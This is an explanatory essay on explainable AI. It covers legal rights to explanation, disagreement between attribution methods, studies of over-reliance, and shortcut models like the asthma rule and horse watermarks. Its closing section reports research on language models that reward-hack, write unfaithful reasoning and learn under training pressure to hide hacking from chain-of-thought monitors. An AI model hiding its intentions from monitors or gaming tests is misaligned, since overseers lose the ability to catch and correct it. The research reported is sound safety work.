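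These answers need different checks. To test a claimed cause, an auditor changes the input and sees whether the score moves. To test a reason, the auditor needs evidence about borrowers and a view on what a lender may fairly hold against someone. The test of a story is whether the applicant stops objecting. If the formula took a point off for being a woman, the bank could truthfully state that cause and still have no reason for the refusal. A loan officer could also think of an excellent reason after seeing the score, even if that reason played no part in producing the score.

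William Swartout's 1983 paper *XPLAIN* distinguished the causes of a program's advice from the reasons for it. The program advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous in slight excess. Earlier expert systems produced explanations by translating their rules into English. A doctor could learn that the program had cut the dose because the patient's calcium was high, but not why high calcium called for a smaller dose. The programmers knew why, but had left it out because the program ran without it. Swartout instead generated the program from stated medical facts, such as that high calcium makes the heart more prone to the dangerous rhythms digitalis can cause, and principles of treatment, such as that if something makes the drug more dangerous, the program should check for it and lower the dose. The system recorded how each step of the program followed from these facts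 and principles, and used the record to justify its advice.

A trained model has no such record. A fitting procedure produced the bank's weight of −0.05 for debt, so there may be no theory of lending behind it. Feature attribution gives the doctor's first kind of answer, but the second has to come from outside the model. Selbst and Barocas, in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* (2018), therefore ask developers to document why they chose their data, target and methods.

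Zerilli thinks modest explanations are still often enough to assess a decision. People accept brief accounts of beliefs and aims from human decision-makers, whether or not those accounts match what happened in the brain. An explanation of a model should likewise be brief, and it should let people predict the model's outputs much better than chance, including for inputs new to the model. One of his examples is a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, a fault that Ribeiro and colleagues had built in to test LIME. Anyone who knows about wolves can dismiss the result once told that "There was snow in the picture". Zerilli accepts that such explanations "merely purport to justify". The person who assesses them has to supply the knowledge of wolves, sentencing or prudent lending.

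Much then depends on how well the explanation predicts. Dressel and Farid showed that two variables, an offender's age and number of previous convictions, predicted reoffending about as accurately as a risk tool with 137 variables. Zerilli cites this as showing that the tool's outputs were predictable from those two variables, but that doesn't follow, because two models can be equally accurate while disagreeing about many individuals. Zerilli also allows an explanation to cite a factor that the model never uses. If a model scores prisoners by age and criminal record, and both correlate with race, an explanation that cites race would be somewhat misleading but still valuable, provided it predicted the scores.

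That is reasonable for someone investigating whether a system disadvantages a group, but risky for someone who wants to act on the explanation. Suppose the debt-only surrogate that matched every decision on file refuses anyone with a debt above 15. The applicant from the earlier example cuts their debt from 20 to 10 and expects approval, but the real formula gives −0.3 and the bank refuses again. This surrogate would fail Zerilli's standard because it is wrong about a new kind of applicant, an error the bank would miss if it tested its explanations only on past applicants.

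### Why lenders might owe applicants an explanation

*The Right to Explanation* (Kate Vredenburgh, 2022) gives the best-developed moral argument, which starts from what she calls informed self-advocacy. Banks, employers and welfare offices apply rules that people cannot easily avoid. To pursue their own interests under those rules, people need to know what the rules reward so they can plan, and how an institution applied the rules to them so they can get mistakes and unfairness corrected. Someone refused a loan, for example, needs to know whether to pay off debt or wait, and whether the bank had the right income on file.

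This argument ties the right to an explanation to what a person can do with the explanation. A reassuring letter would not satisfy that right, and neither would a full list of a deep network's weights. Because the right protects an interest, it can be weighed against other interests, such as a bank's interest in stopping applicants from gaming its formula.

Wasserman-Rozen, Gilad-Bachrach and Elkin-Koren doubt that explanation software can meet this need. In *Lost in Translation* (2024), they argue that giving reasons serves three functions in law. It offers due process to the person affected and treats that person as an agent. It can improve the decision, because an official who has to write down reasons may discover that they don't hold up. It also strengthens the authority of the whole system. They conclude that software-generated explanations fail at the first two functions but are extremely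 well suited to the third. Because such explanations could make a system look more legitimate without protecting anyone, they urge regulators to reconsider the right to explanation.

They are surely right that a post hoc explanation doesn't improve the decision it explains. The model computes the score first, and the attributions don't change it. Their conclusion about the person affected is less secure. Suppose the applicant's income is really 60 and a clerk typed 40. With the right figure the score would be exactly 0, and the bank would approve the loan. If the explanation includes the income of 40, the applicant can catch the error, and letting people catch errors is a large part of what due process is for. The bank can also have people write the reasons for the formula, with evidence, and defend them to a regulator, while it uses software to tell each applicant how the formula scored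 them.

### What the law makes a lender tell an applicant

In the EU, the main duties come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects. It makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still demand human intervention, put their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

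Buying a credit score from another company does not necessarily free a lender from these duties. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the Court of Justice of the EU treated a credit score as itself an automated decision in the 2023 SCHUFA case if a third party "draws strongly" on it when deciding about a contract.

Lawyers argued for years about whether the GDPR contained a right to an explanation, because the word "explanation" appears only in its preamble. The Court of Justice of the EU settled the question in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), ruling that the right exists. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting", and claimed that trade secrecy excused it from saying more. According to the Austrian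 court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good, although the assessment had found her not creditworthy.

That court's expert thought the customer should get her data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges of data that earned the same value. To let her check this, the company would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule over the surrounding year. The Court of Justice of the EU instead required the company to describe the procedure and principles it "actually applied", in a concise and intelligible form, so that the customer understands which of her data it used. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard, but complexity does not excuse the company from explaining. The Austrian court could find it sufficient for the company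 to tell her how far different data would have changed the result, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

Under the same judgment, Austria could not keep its general rule against access that would reveal a trade secret. A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs both sides' interests. An applicant may therefore have to rely on an official to review what the explanation leaves out.

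These GDPR provisions may change. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objects that the European Commission's proposed revision would stop treating Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026), and negotiations with the Parliament were the next step. The existing text applies until those negotiations produce a law.

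The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that applies even when a decision is not fully automated. *Article 86*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, lets a person ask whoever used a high-risk AI system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it. It could help an applicant whose loan officer used the score but made the final decision.

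Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date, but it may have little effect yet. It covers the high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which include AI that assesses people's creditworthiness, as the leasing federation Leaseurope notes. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council of the EU postponed the rules that classify those systems as high-risk (*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026). Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, according to the amended text in Holistic AI's *Article 113*. Article 86 may already bind lenders because it refers to the list directly, or it may bind nobody until the classification rules take effect.

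Another amendment applies the Act to operators of older high-risk systems only if the design changes significantly after the new start date, with a separate 2030 deadline for systems intended for public authorities. Read literally, this would let a private bank keep using its current loan model for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. An applicant in December 2026 has a stronger claim under the GDPR.

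In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers credit refusals by both people and machines. Its implementing rule, Regulation B, generally gives a lender 30 days after receiving a completed application to notify the applicant of a refusal. The notice must give the specific principal reasons or offer them on request. A lender cannot just say that the applicant fell short of a qualifying score. The official commentary suggests that more than four reasons are unlikely to help. It also lets the lender write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the agency that supplied the report and tell the applicant about the right to dispute errors.

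Regulation B calls these "reasons", but they are causes in the sense used here. Its commentary requires a lender to disclose a factor such as the age of the applicant's car even if its connection with creditworthiness is unclear. The lender must truthfully state what lowered the score, but the notice need not justify using that factor.

| Law | When it applies to the loan | What the bank must say | Example |
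|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | On request, if the decision was solely automated | Which data it used, and how it got from them to the refusal | "We used your income, debt and years employed. With a debt of 4 instead of 20, we would have approved the loan." |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, if the system is high-risk; doubtful before December 2027 | The role of the AI system and the main elements of the decision | "The score recommended refusal. An officer checked your documents and agreed, mainly because of your debt." |
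| Regulation B | Any refusal of credit | The specific principal reasons | "Length of employment; amount of debt" |

All three examples could accurately describe the same refusal, but the applicant could learn what would have brought approval only from the first. None of them contains evidence that the formula is a good way to choose borrowers.

### When explanations disagree or mislead

A bank that must state the principal reasons for a decision has to be able to identify them. For credit scores, the commentary on Regulation B lets the lender compare the applicant, factor by factor, with either the average of all applicants or people who only just passed. In the loan example, the main reason was employment under the first comparison and debt under the second. If the two people used in that example are typical of their groups, the bank can lawfully put either factor first.

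The choice is wider with complex models. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, 21 of whom had encountered contradictory explanations in their daily work. They then compared six attribution methods, including LIME and a version of SHAP, on tabular data, text and images. They measured, for example, what share of the top few features two methods had in common, and whether the methods agreed on the order of those features and the direction of their effects. The methods often disagreed. When shown conflicting explanations, many practitioners chose between them by rules of thumb, such as picking a method they already favoured or a result that fitted their intuition.

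Some disagreement between methods is harmless because they measure different things. LIME's slopes for the loan formula rank employment first if it is measured in years and last if it is measured in months, unless the software rescales the inputs. An engineer can learn from all of these results, but an applicant gets one letter, and the bank chooses which result goes into it.

*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack et al., 2020) shows how a bank can go further and hide discrimination from both methods. LIME and SHAP query the model with artificial variations on a real case, and many of these look unlike any real person. Suppose the bank refuses women. It can train a second model to tell real applications from artificial ones, then apply the discriminatory rule to the real ones and a harmless rule, such as one that uses only income, to the artificial ones. An auditor who runs LIME gets an explanation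 of the harmless rule, while the bank keeps refusing women.

Slack and colleagues built such models with data on criminal defendants, on crime in US communities and on German borrowers. For the borrowers, the hidden rule was based on gender. The disguise worked better against LIME than against SHAP. It depends on the bank recognising the auditor's queries, so more realistic variations would make the disguise harder. Testing outcomes across many real applicants might also expose the bias without any explanation. Zerilli thinks explanations from the systems he discusses can be taken in good faith, because he considers those systems too simple to have deceptive motives. The experiment weakens that assumption, because the bank has such motives even if its model has none.

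Bordt, Finck, Raidl and von Luxburg built a general argument on this conflict of interest in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022). An engineer debugging a model wants an accurate explanation and has no reason to distort it. A bank explaining a refusal wants to avoid complaints and lawsuits, while the applicant wants grounds for them. The bank picks the explanation method, its settings and the point of comparison. A complex model usually has no single correct explanation, so the bank can choose a convenient one without saying anything false. The applicant has no access to the model and cannot check the explanation. A regulator with enough access to check it could examine the model directly and would hardly need the explanation.

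They conclude that post hoc explanations cannot deliver the transparency the law seeks in such settings. This holds well for attributions, which an applicant has almost no way to test. A counterfactual is easier to test. If the bank promises that a debt of 4 would have been enough, an applicant who returns with that debt and is otherwise unchanged can hold the bank to it, though the bank can still choose which counterfactual to mention. Lawmakers could also reduce the bank's freedom by prescribing the comparison, which Regulation B does not do. For an interpretable formula like the one in the example, that would fully determine the attributions.

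### Whether explanations help people judge an output

Loan officers, unlike applicants, have to decide whether to accept an output, as do doctors who use diagnostic software. A good explanation should make them more likely to reject a bad output.

Jabbour and colleagues tested this on 457 hospital clinicians in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023). The clinicians read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI they were 73.0% accurate. They then saw predictions from a standard model and from models that the researchers had deliberately biased. One biased model, for example, leaned towards pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw heat maps that explained each prediction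 by showing which parts of the X-ray had influenced the model. The biased models' heat maps highlighted regions with no bearing on the diagnosis.

| AI prediction | Change from the 73.0% baseline, no explanation | Change with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The harm from the biased predictions far exceeded the benefit from the standard ones, and the heat maps barely reduced it. The heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so the true effect could be zero or a useful improvement. Even at the top of that range, clinicians would have done worse with the biased model than with no AI. The study tested only one type of explanation, using written cases in an online survey, so it doesn't show that clinicians would miss a bias described in words. Two thirds of the participants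 didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased, which may be why the odd heat maps didn't alarm them.

Other experiments have found similar results. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal and colleagues gave people AI advice as they judged the sentiment of reviews and answered law school admission test questions. The people and the AI were about equally accurate at these tasks. Explanations made people more likely to accept the advice, whether it was right or wrong. People who saw explanations did no better with the AI's help than those who saw only its confidence in its advice.

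Over-reliance can occur with transparent models as well as with post hoc explanations. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2021), Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked people to estimate apartment prices with the help of a model. Some saw a simple linear model with all its weights, and others saw only its inputs and output. A short, visible formula helped people predict the model's output. But people who could see the weights were worse at noticing the model's large mistakes on unusual apartments, apparently because they had too much information.

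People may respond to the presence of a reason without examining its content. In 1978, Langer, Blank and Chanowitz had someone ask to jump the queue at a photocopier. With five pages to copy, 60% of people agreed when they heard no reason and 93% when the person added "because I have to make copies", which told them nothing new. When the person said they were in a rush, 94% agreed. With twenty pages, only being in a rush raised agreement. People apparently paid more attention to the reason when the favour was bigger.

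Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, tried empty explanations with a chess program. They had online workers solve up to ten practice puzzles and five test puzzles about two attacking tactics, forks and pins. When a worker made a wrong move in a practice puzzle, the program recommended the right one. One group got no explanation with the recommendation, a second got an empty one, such as "This move is the most advantageous", and a third got a useful one, such as "This forks the king and rook with your pawn". No group got help on the test puzzles.

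People who had received useful explanations averaged 0.129 on the test, compared with 0.102 for those who had received empty ones, on a measure that rewards speed and few moves. But they did not rate their explanations as more informative, and satisfaction did not differ significantly between the groups, so a questionnaire alone would not have shown the benefit.

The abstract goes further and says that most explanations, whatever their quality, increase satisfaction. The experiment did not show this, because people with empty explanations were no more satisfied than people with none. Shymanski and colleagues suspect that the messages annoyed people, since the rest of the screen blurred when one appeared. With about 30 respondents in each group, the study could also have missed a moderate difference, so it cannot establish that empty and useful explanations satisfy people equally. The test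 results also need caution, because people with useful explanations did not do significantly better than people with none, and only 208 of 371 attempts, from 70 people, remained after the researchers removed unfinished, very slow and error-filled ones. The experiment gives good grounds for measuring what people can do with an explanation, but it is weak evidence that empty explanations win people over. An earlier small study of a nutrition app by Eiband and colleagues gives more direct evidence, since empty explanations raised trust about as much as real ones.

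### Calibrated trust and the power to contest

Defenders of explanation can accept most of these results and reply that they count only against using explanations to increase trust, which is the wrong goal because more trust doesn't help when the system is wrong. The goal should be well-calibrated trust, which means relying on a system when it is right and overruling it when it is wrong. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps with this only as far as it lets people check the answer. A heat map may show which parts of an image influenced a model's answer, but it doesn't let a clinician check whether the patient has pneumonia.

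*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023) reports five experiments with 731 people that support this view. In the main task, people had to find the way out of a maze, and an AI suggested an exit. Explanations made no difference with easy mazes, but with hard ones a highlighted path reduced over-reliance, because checking whether the path crosses a wall is much less work than solving the maze. Explanations that were hard to check lacked this advantage. People also relied less on wrong answers when more money was at stake, which suggests that over-reliance is partly a choice to save effort.

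Changing how people get the AI's advice can also help. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested 199 people on choosing healthier substitutes for ingredients in a meal. Some had to decide before seeing the AI's advice, wait for it, or ask for it. These people accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who got the advice and an explanation immediately. Participants also liked the more effective designs less, so a company that chose its design by user satisfaction would tend to choose a less effective one.

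If an attribution shows that a low income counted against a loan applicant, the loan officer can compare the income figure with a payslip in a few seconds. But no explanation lets the officer check whether the applicant will default. The maze results should therefore apply much better to errors in the data than to errors in the formula.

For contestability, an explanation must instead help the applicant get a wrong decision changed. The most useful evidence comes from a US Federal Trade Commission study published in 2013, in which 1,001 people went through their credit reports with help. About a quarter found an error that might affect their credit score, and about a fifth got a report corrected after a dispute. For around 5% of all participants, the correction raised the score enough to move them into a better risk category, which could mean a cheaper loan. Participants saw their data but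 had no explanation of the scoring formula, so the study supports disclosing inputs more than explaining models. An explanation could still show which of several errors is worth disputing.

There is less evidence about contesting a model's decisions. Yurrita and colleagues (2023) asked 267 people to imagine that an algorithm had decided on a loan application. Explanations made them feel better informed, and the chance to appeal made them see the procedure as fairer. The study measured feelings about an imaginary decision, so it cannot show whether explanations lead to more successful appeals.

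A right to contest a decision is also less useful if it takes years to exercise. In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had failed to explain its assessment of the phone customer. When she tried to enforce the ruling, the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcement, refused, saying the company had already told her enough, although it had added nothing since the ruling. She had to go to court again, and in February 2025, more than five years after she had won, the Court of Justice of the EU was still deciding what the explanation had to contain.

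## Explaining to control and improve a system

Controlling a system means finding its faults and preventing the harm they would cause. These faults are often mundane. If an input pushes predictions in the opposite direction from what specialists expect, someone may have swapped the labels of two classes. If the model ignores an input that ought to matter, a processing step may have garbled it. Improving a system means making the model better, which doesn't have to start from a fault. Molnar, for instance, entered a competition to predict water supply and found that snow in the surrounding mountains was the most important input. Trying other sources of snow data then improved the model.

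A repair takes four steps: detect that something is wrong, locate the cause, change the data or the model, and test again. For example, the loan formula with the extra penalty has a sudden drop in score at a debt of 15. An officer detects it when two applicants, both employed for two years, get scores 0.31 apart although they differ only in their debts of 14.9 and 15.1. An analyst plots the score for applicants with three or more years of employment and finds no drop, so the cause must be the penalty. The bank replaces the penalty with a smoother one, then checks that near-identical applicants get similar scores and that the new formula predicts repayment at least as well as the old one.

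The plot showed where the fault was, but not what should replace the penalty or whether the new formula was better. Moshkovitz and colleagues complain that people often generate explanations, then discard them without acting on them.

### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a mid-1990s project, involving several institutions, that tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset they reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor.

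The project also tried a program that learned if-then rules. It was less accurate than the networks, but people could read its rules, and one rule assigned a lower risk of death to pneumonia patients with a history of asthma. The pattern was real, because hospitals had usually sent these patients straight to intensive care. A system that used the pattern to decide whom to admit might have denied them the care that had lowered their risk.

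The researchers saw the rule only in the output of the rule learner, and inferred that the neural networks must have learned it too. They knew several ways to repair the networks, such as retraining them without the asthma patients, deleting the asthma feature, or relabelling all the asthma patients as having died. But they rejected the networks because they couldn't tell what else needed repair. If pregnant women had also received extra care, for example, a network might have recommended against admitting them.

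The project went ahead with interpretable models, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers risk. Biecek and Samek stress that "transparent" models in general are not necessarily correct. But this error was entirely in one negative weight, which the researchers could set to zero or make positive.

Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 features, and trained a more flexible interpretable model. It has the form

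log-odds of death = β₀ + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(xᵢ, xⱼ)

where β₀ is a constant, each fⱼ is a curve for one feature, and each fᵢⱼ covers a pair of features that interact. Doctors can inspect every curve as a graph and every pair as a heat map. The model had 56 such terms, and its AUC of 0.857 was the highest of the five methods compared. Its asthma term lowered the risk, as before. So did its terms for chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, which the original project had not noticed. Caruana and colleagues suspect the same cause, that these patients get earlier and more aggressive care, but wanted to investigate before editing those terms.

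In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana explains that the project had missed the problem with chest pain because the rule learner had produced no rule about it, although the neural network had probably learned it. This shows that the project was right to reject the networks. It also shows that a readable model can miss faults in a black box trained on the same data, since the readable model may not have learned all of them.

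The repair is simple arithmetic. On the log-odds scale, −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%, close to the average in this dataset. Suppose the asthma term is −0.3. An otherwise average patient with asthma then has a predicted risk of 7.6%. If doctors change the term to +0.3, the prediction rises to 13.0%, and a hospital that admits everyone above 10% would now admit this patient. Deleting the asthma feature and retraining the model would be less reliable, because the new model could pick up some of the same pattern from wheezing, which is also among the 46 features.

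Testing the repaired model is harder. The asthma patients in the test data had received the same intensive care as those in the training data, so a model that correctly treats asthma as dangerous would probably score worse on them. A fair test would need data on asthma patients who did not receive that care, but Caruana and colleagues note that changing patients' care to collect such data is usually unethical. The repair therefore has to be based on medical knowledge. Whether the model needs repair also depends on its use. In a set of slides, Caruana (2022) calls the original model correct for health insurers, who want to predict what will happen under existing care, but says it needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

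The graphs also exposed a problem in the data. The heart rate curve had an odd shape, and Caruana and colleagues found that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120. Apparently someone had counted all rates in that range as normal and entered them as 0, which was the value for 91% of patients.

### The tag in the horse pictures

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used a post hoc explanation to find a shortcut. They compared two image classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public set of 9,963 photographs. One was a deep neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique that summarises the statistics of small patches of an image. Both were very accurate on test pictures of horses.

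Lapuschkin and colleagues explained individual predictions with layer-wise relevance propagation, a form of feature attribution. The method passes the output score back through the model layer by layer, dividing it among the pixels so that their shares add up to the score. A heat map shows which pixels got the largest shares. For the neural network, these were the pixels showing the horse and its rider, while for the Fisher vector classifier they were in the lower left corner, which contained a tag naming the source of the photograph.

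About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the pictures were collected automatically from the photo-sharing site Flickr, where horse pictures very often had a copyright watermark, and neither the organisers of the PASCAL VOC competition nor its participants noticed this for many years. The test pictures contained the same tags, so the classifier's test results did not reveal the problem.

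Lapuschkin and colleagues then cut the tag out of horse pictures. The Fisher vector classifier's confidence fell sharply, while the neural network's hardly changed. When they pasted a tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the Fisher vector classifier changed its answer from car to horse. The heat map had shown where to look, but these edits were needed to establish that the tag mattered. To repair the classifier, a developer could remove the tags or spread them evenly over all kinds of pictures, retrain it, and test it on horses without tags.

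Researchers call a model like this a "Clever Hans" predictor, after a horse that seemed to understand human language. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that Hans was reading his questioners' faces and could not answer when he couldn't see them. The investigators could discover this by hiding the face, without explaining the horse's brain. The heat map suggested a comparable test for the image classifier. Testing the classifier on photographs from another source might also have exposed the problem, but not its cause.

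*Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* adds that a single explained image can be enough to detect such a fault. But that depends on luck. Lapuschkin and colleagues looked through heat maps for all 20 classes of object and still missed a shortcut in the neural network that had seemed sound on horses. They found it only when software grouped similar heat maps from across the dataset, so that a person could inspect a few groups instead of thousands of images. The network recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges to make pictures square, which was mostly plain blue in aeroplane pictures. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

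### Faults that nobody suspects

A tag in the corner is easy to recognise as a shortcut once a heat map highlights it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, studied the harder case where the developer doesn't know what the shortcut might be. They planted shortcuts in three tasks: estimating bone age from hand X-rays, assessing knee X-rays, and recognising dog breeds. The shortcut was a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, which marked one class in the training data. In the bone-age task, for example, they put the tag on the X-rays of children who had not reached puberty.

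They then confirmed that the models had learned the shortcuts. They added the tag, stripes or blur to images that a model had assigned to other classes, and counted how often the model switched to the linked class. They considered a model faulty if it switched more than 85% of the time, and normal if it switched less than 10% of the time for every shortcut.

Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation. The first was heat maps, which they produced with four attribution methods. The second, TCAV, measured how much a model's predictions depended on a concept the user had to specify in advance. The third ranked training examples by their influence on a prediction. To compare heat maps, they used a standard measure of visual similarity, on which 0.2 to 0.4 is weak, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate and above 0.75 is high. The table gives the range of scores across the four attribution methods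 when the shortcut was a tag. An "ideal map" highlights only the tag.

| Comparison | Bone age | Knee | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.65–0.81 | 0.47–0.76 | 0.71–0.88 |
| Normal model on tagged images, against the ideal map | 0.46–0.61 | 0.41–0.63 | 0.73–0.81 |
| Faulty model against normal model, both on untagged images | 0.35–0.75 | 0.32–0.66 | 0.39–0.64 |

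The heat maps highlighted the tag both when a faulty model was using it and when a normal model wasn't. For dog breeds, the two results were almost the same. A highlighted tag is therefore a reason to run a test like the one with the Ferrari, but it doesn't show on its own that a model is faulty.

The last row represents a developer who has no tagged images to inspect. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heat maps don't reveal the shortcut in this case, but their results are more ambiguous. The scores were 0.42 or lower for every method except guided backpropagation, so the heat maps of faulty and normal models did look different. But a developer who has only the faulty model can't compare the two, and a difference between two heat maps doesn't point to a tag that is in neither image. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the way Adebayo and colleagues measured detection, and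 finds that explanations often contain substantial information about a shortcut, though in forms that people often can't perceive. That fits the aeroplane case, where software found a pattern that people had missed in the same heat maps.

Results were worse for the blurred background. All the attribution methods performed poorly on it, and so did TCAV, even when the researchers specified blur as the concept to test. TCAV did detect tags and stripes when the researchers specified them, but it cannot test for a concept that nobody has thought of.

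Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. The scale ran from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). The table shows the median answers for a classifier that relied on a shortcut.

| What people saw | No warning about shortcuts | Warned about possible shortcuts |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 |
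| Heat maps (SmoothGrad) | 3 | 3 |
| Concepts (TCAV) | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had a warning and used TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without a warning, explanations made people more doubtful of the faulty model, but not enough to stop its use. People who saw heat maps or concepts gave the normal model a median rating of 4 and the faulty one a 3, whereas people who saw only predictions gave both a 4. For images, at least, post hoc explanations are much more useful for confirming a suspected fault than for discovering that a model has one. Adebayo and colleagues tested only images and leave open whether the results extend to other kinds of data.

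### Repairing language models from the inside

What a language model has learned about asthma is spread over many weights that also serve other purposes, so a developer cannot remove it by setting a single term to zero. Many researchers are therefore looking for meaningful units inside the network. Of the papers that Moshkovitz and colleagues analysed, 31% dealt with concept-based explanations, compared with 18% for feature attribution. One popular tool is the sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to express the model's internal activity as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. Ideally, each feature stands for one recognisable concept. A developer could then trace a fault to a feature and correct the fault by turning that feature up or down while the model runs, which researchers call steering.

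Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *AxBench*, using two of Google's small Gemma 2 models. The models had to work a given concept into their answers while still following instructions and writing fluently. Asking for the concept in the prompt worked best, followed by fine-tuning (further training on suitable examples). Steering with sparse autoencoder features did much worse. The features were also worse than simpler methods at detecting whether a concept was present. One of these methods takes the difference between the model's average internal activity on texts that contain the concept and its average on texts that don't.

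Adding a topic to an answer is a different task from removing a fault, so the result doesn't rule out repairs of this kind. But a developer who already knows what is wrong and can describe the behaviour they want should try prompting or fine-tuning first.

Features are more useful when a developer lacks the data for an ordinary repair. In *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024), Marks and colleagues trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using only male professors and female nurses, so gender was a perfect shortcut. A person then read the features that influenced the classifier and switched off those that seemed irrelevant to the profession, such as features for gendered words. The repaired classifier did much better on biographies that included female professors and male nurses. This repair went through all four steps, but the researchers had planted the shortcut,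 so they knew there was one to find. They also needed balanced data for the final test, which a developer with the same problem might not have.

### Written reasoning and the effect of pressure

Many language models write out reasoning steps before they answer. A person or a second model can use these steps as an explanation for control, reading them while the first model is working and stepping in before it does harm. The steps need no separate explanation method, and anyone who understands the subject can follow them. But they may not be faithful, because a model can write down one line of reasoning and compute its answer in another way.

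One use is to catch reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in training without doing the task as intended. Lapuschkin and colleagues found an early case in a network that played a pinball video game better than people do. Its heat maps did not highlight the flippers, because the network had learned to move the ball to a high-scoring switch and nudge the table so that the ball triggered the switch endlessly. Language models that write software can similarly make the tests pass without solving the problem. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025) had a second language model read the reasoning that a frontier model wrote while working on coding tasks. This could catch far more reward hacking than watching only the actions and outputs, even when the monitor was the weaker model.

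A monitor of this kind catches only what the model writes down. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to questions and measured how often a model mentioned a hint when it had evidently used it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Much stronger models have since replaced both, so the percentages are weak evidence about current systems, but the method is still a good way to test faithfulness. Easy questions with hints may also understate how useful written reasoning is on long tasks, where a model has more need to write down its plans.

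A related benchmark, CoTControl, measures how well a model can control its written reasoning when asked. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on it than all current models. Nobody knew about this ability when the model came out, because the benchmark didn't exist yet. A high score shows only that a model would be better able to hide something, not that it does.

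Training can also make written reasoning less faithful, most obviously when developers penalise what it contains. When Baker and colleagues trained a model too much with such a penalty, it learned to keep its intentions out of its written reasoning while it went on hacking. Milder pressure can have a similar effect. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a study by the UK AI Security Institute, describes training open models on tasks they could cheat on. When the training penalised drifting too far from the original model's behaviour, the models learned to cheat while their written reasoning described an honest attempt. A likely reason is that the original model's reasoning had also described honest attempts, so the penalty favoured similar text.

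Google came across the problem when it mistakenly applied a penalty for reward hacking to a model's written reasoning during a training run, which Dragan and Popa (2026) describe in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The run was small and did not produce any model that Google released. During training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the written reasoning, while features of the solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures are from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), in a passage that Cheng quotes.

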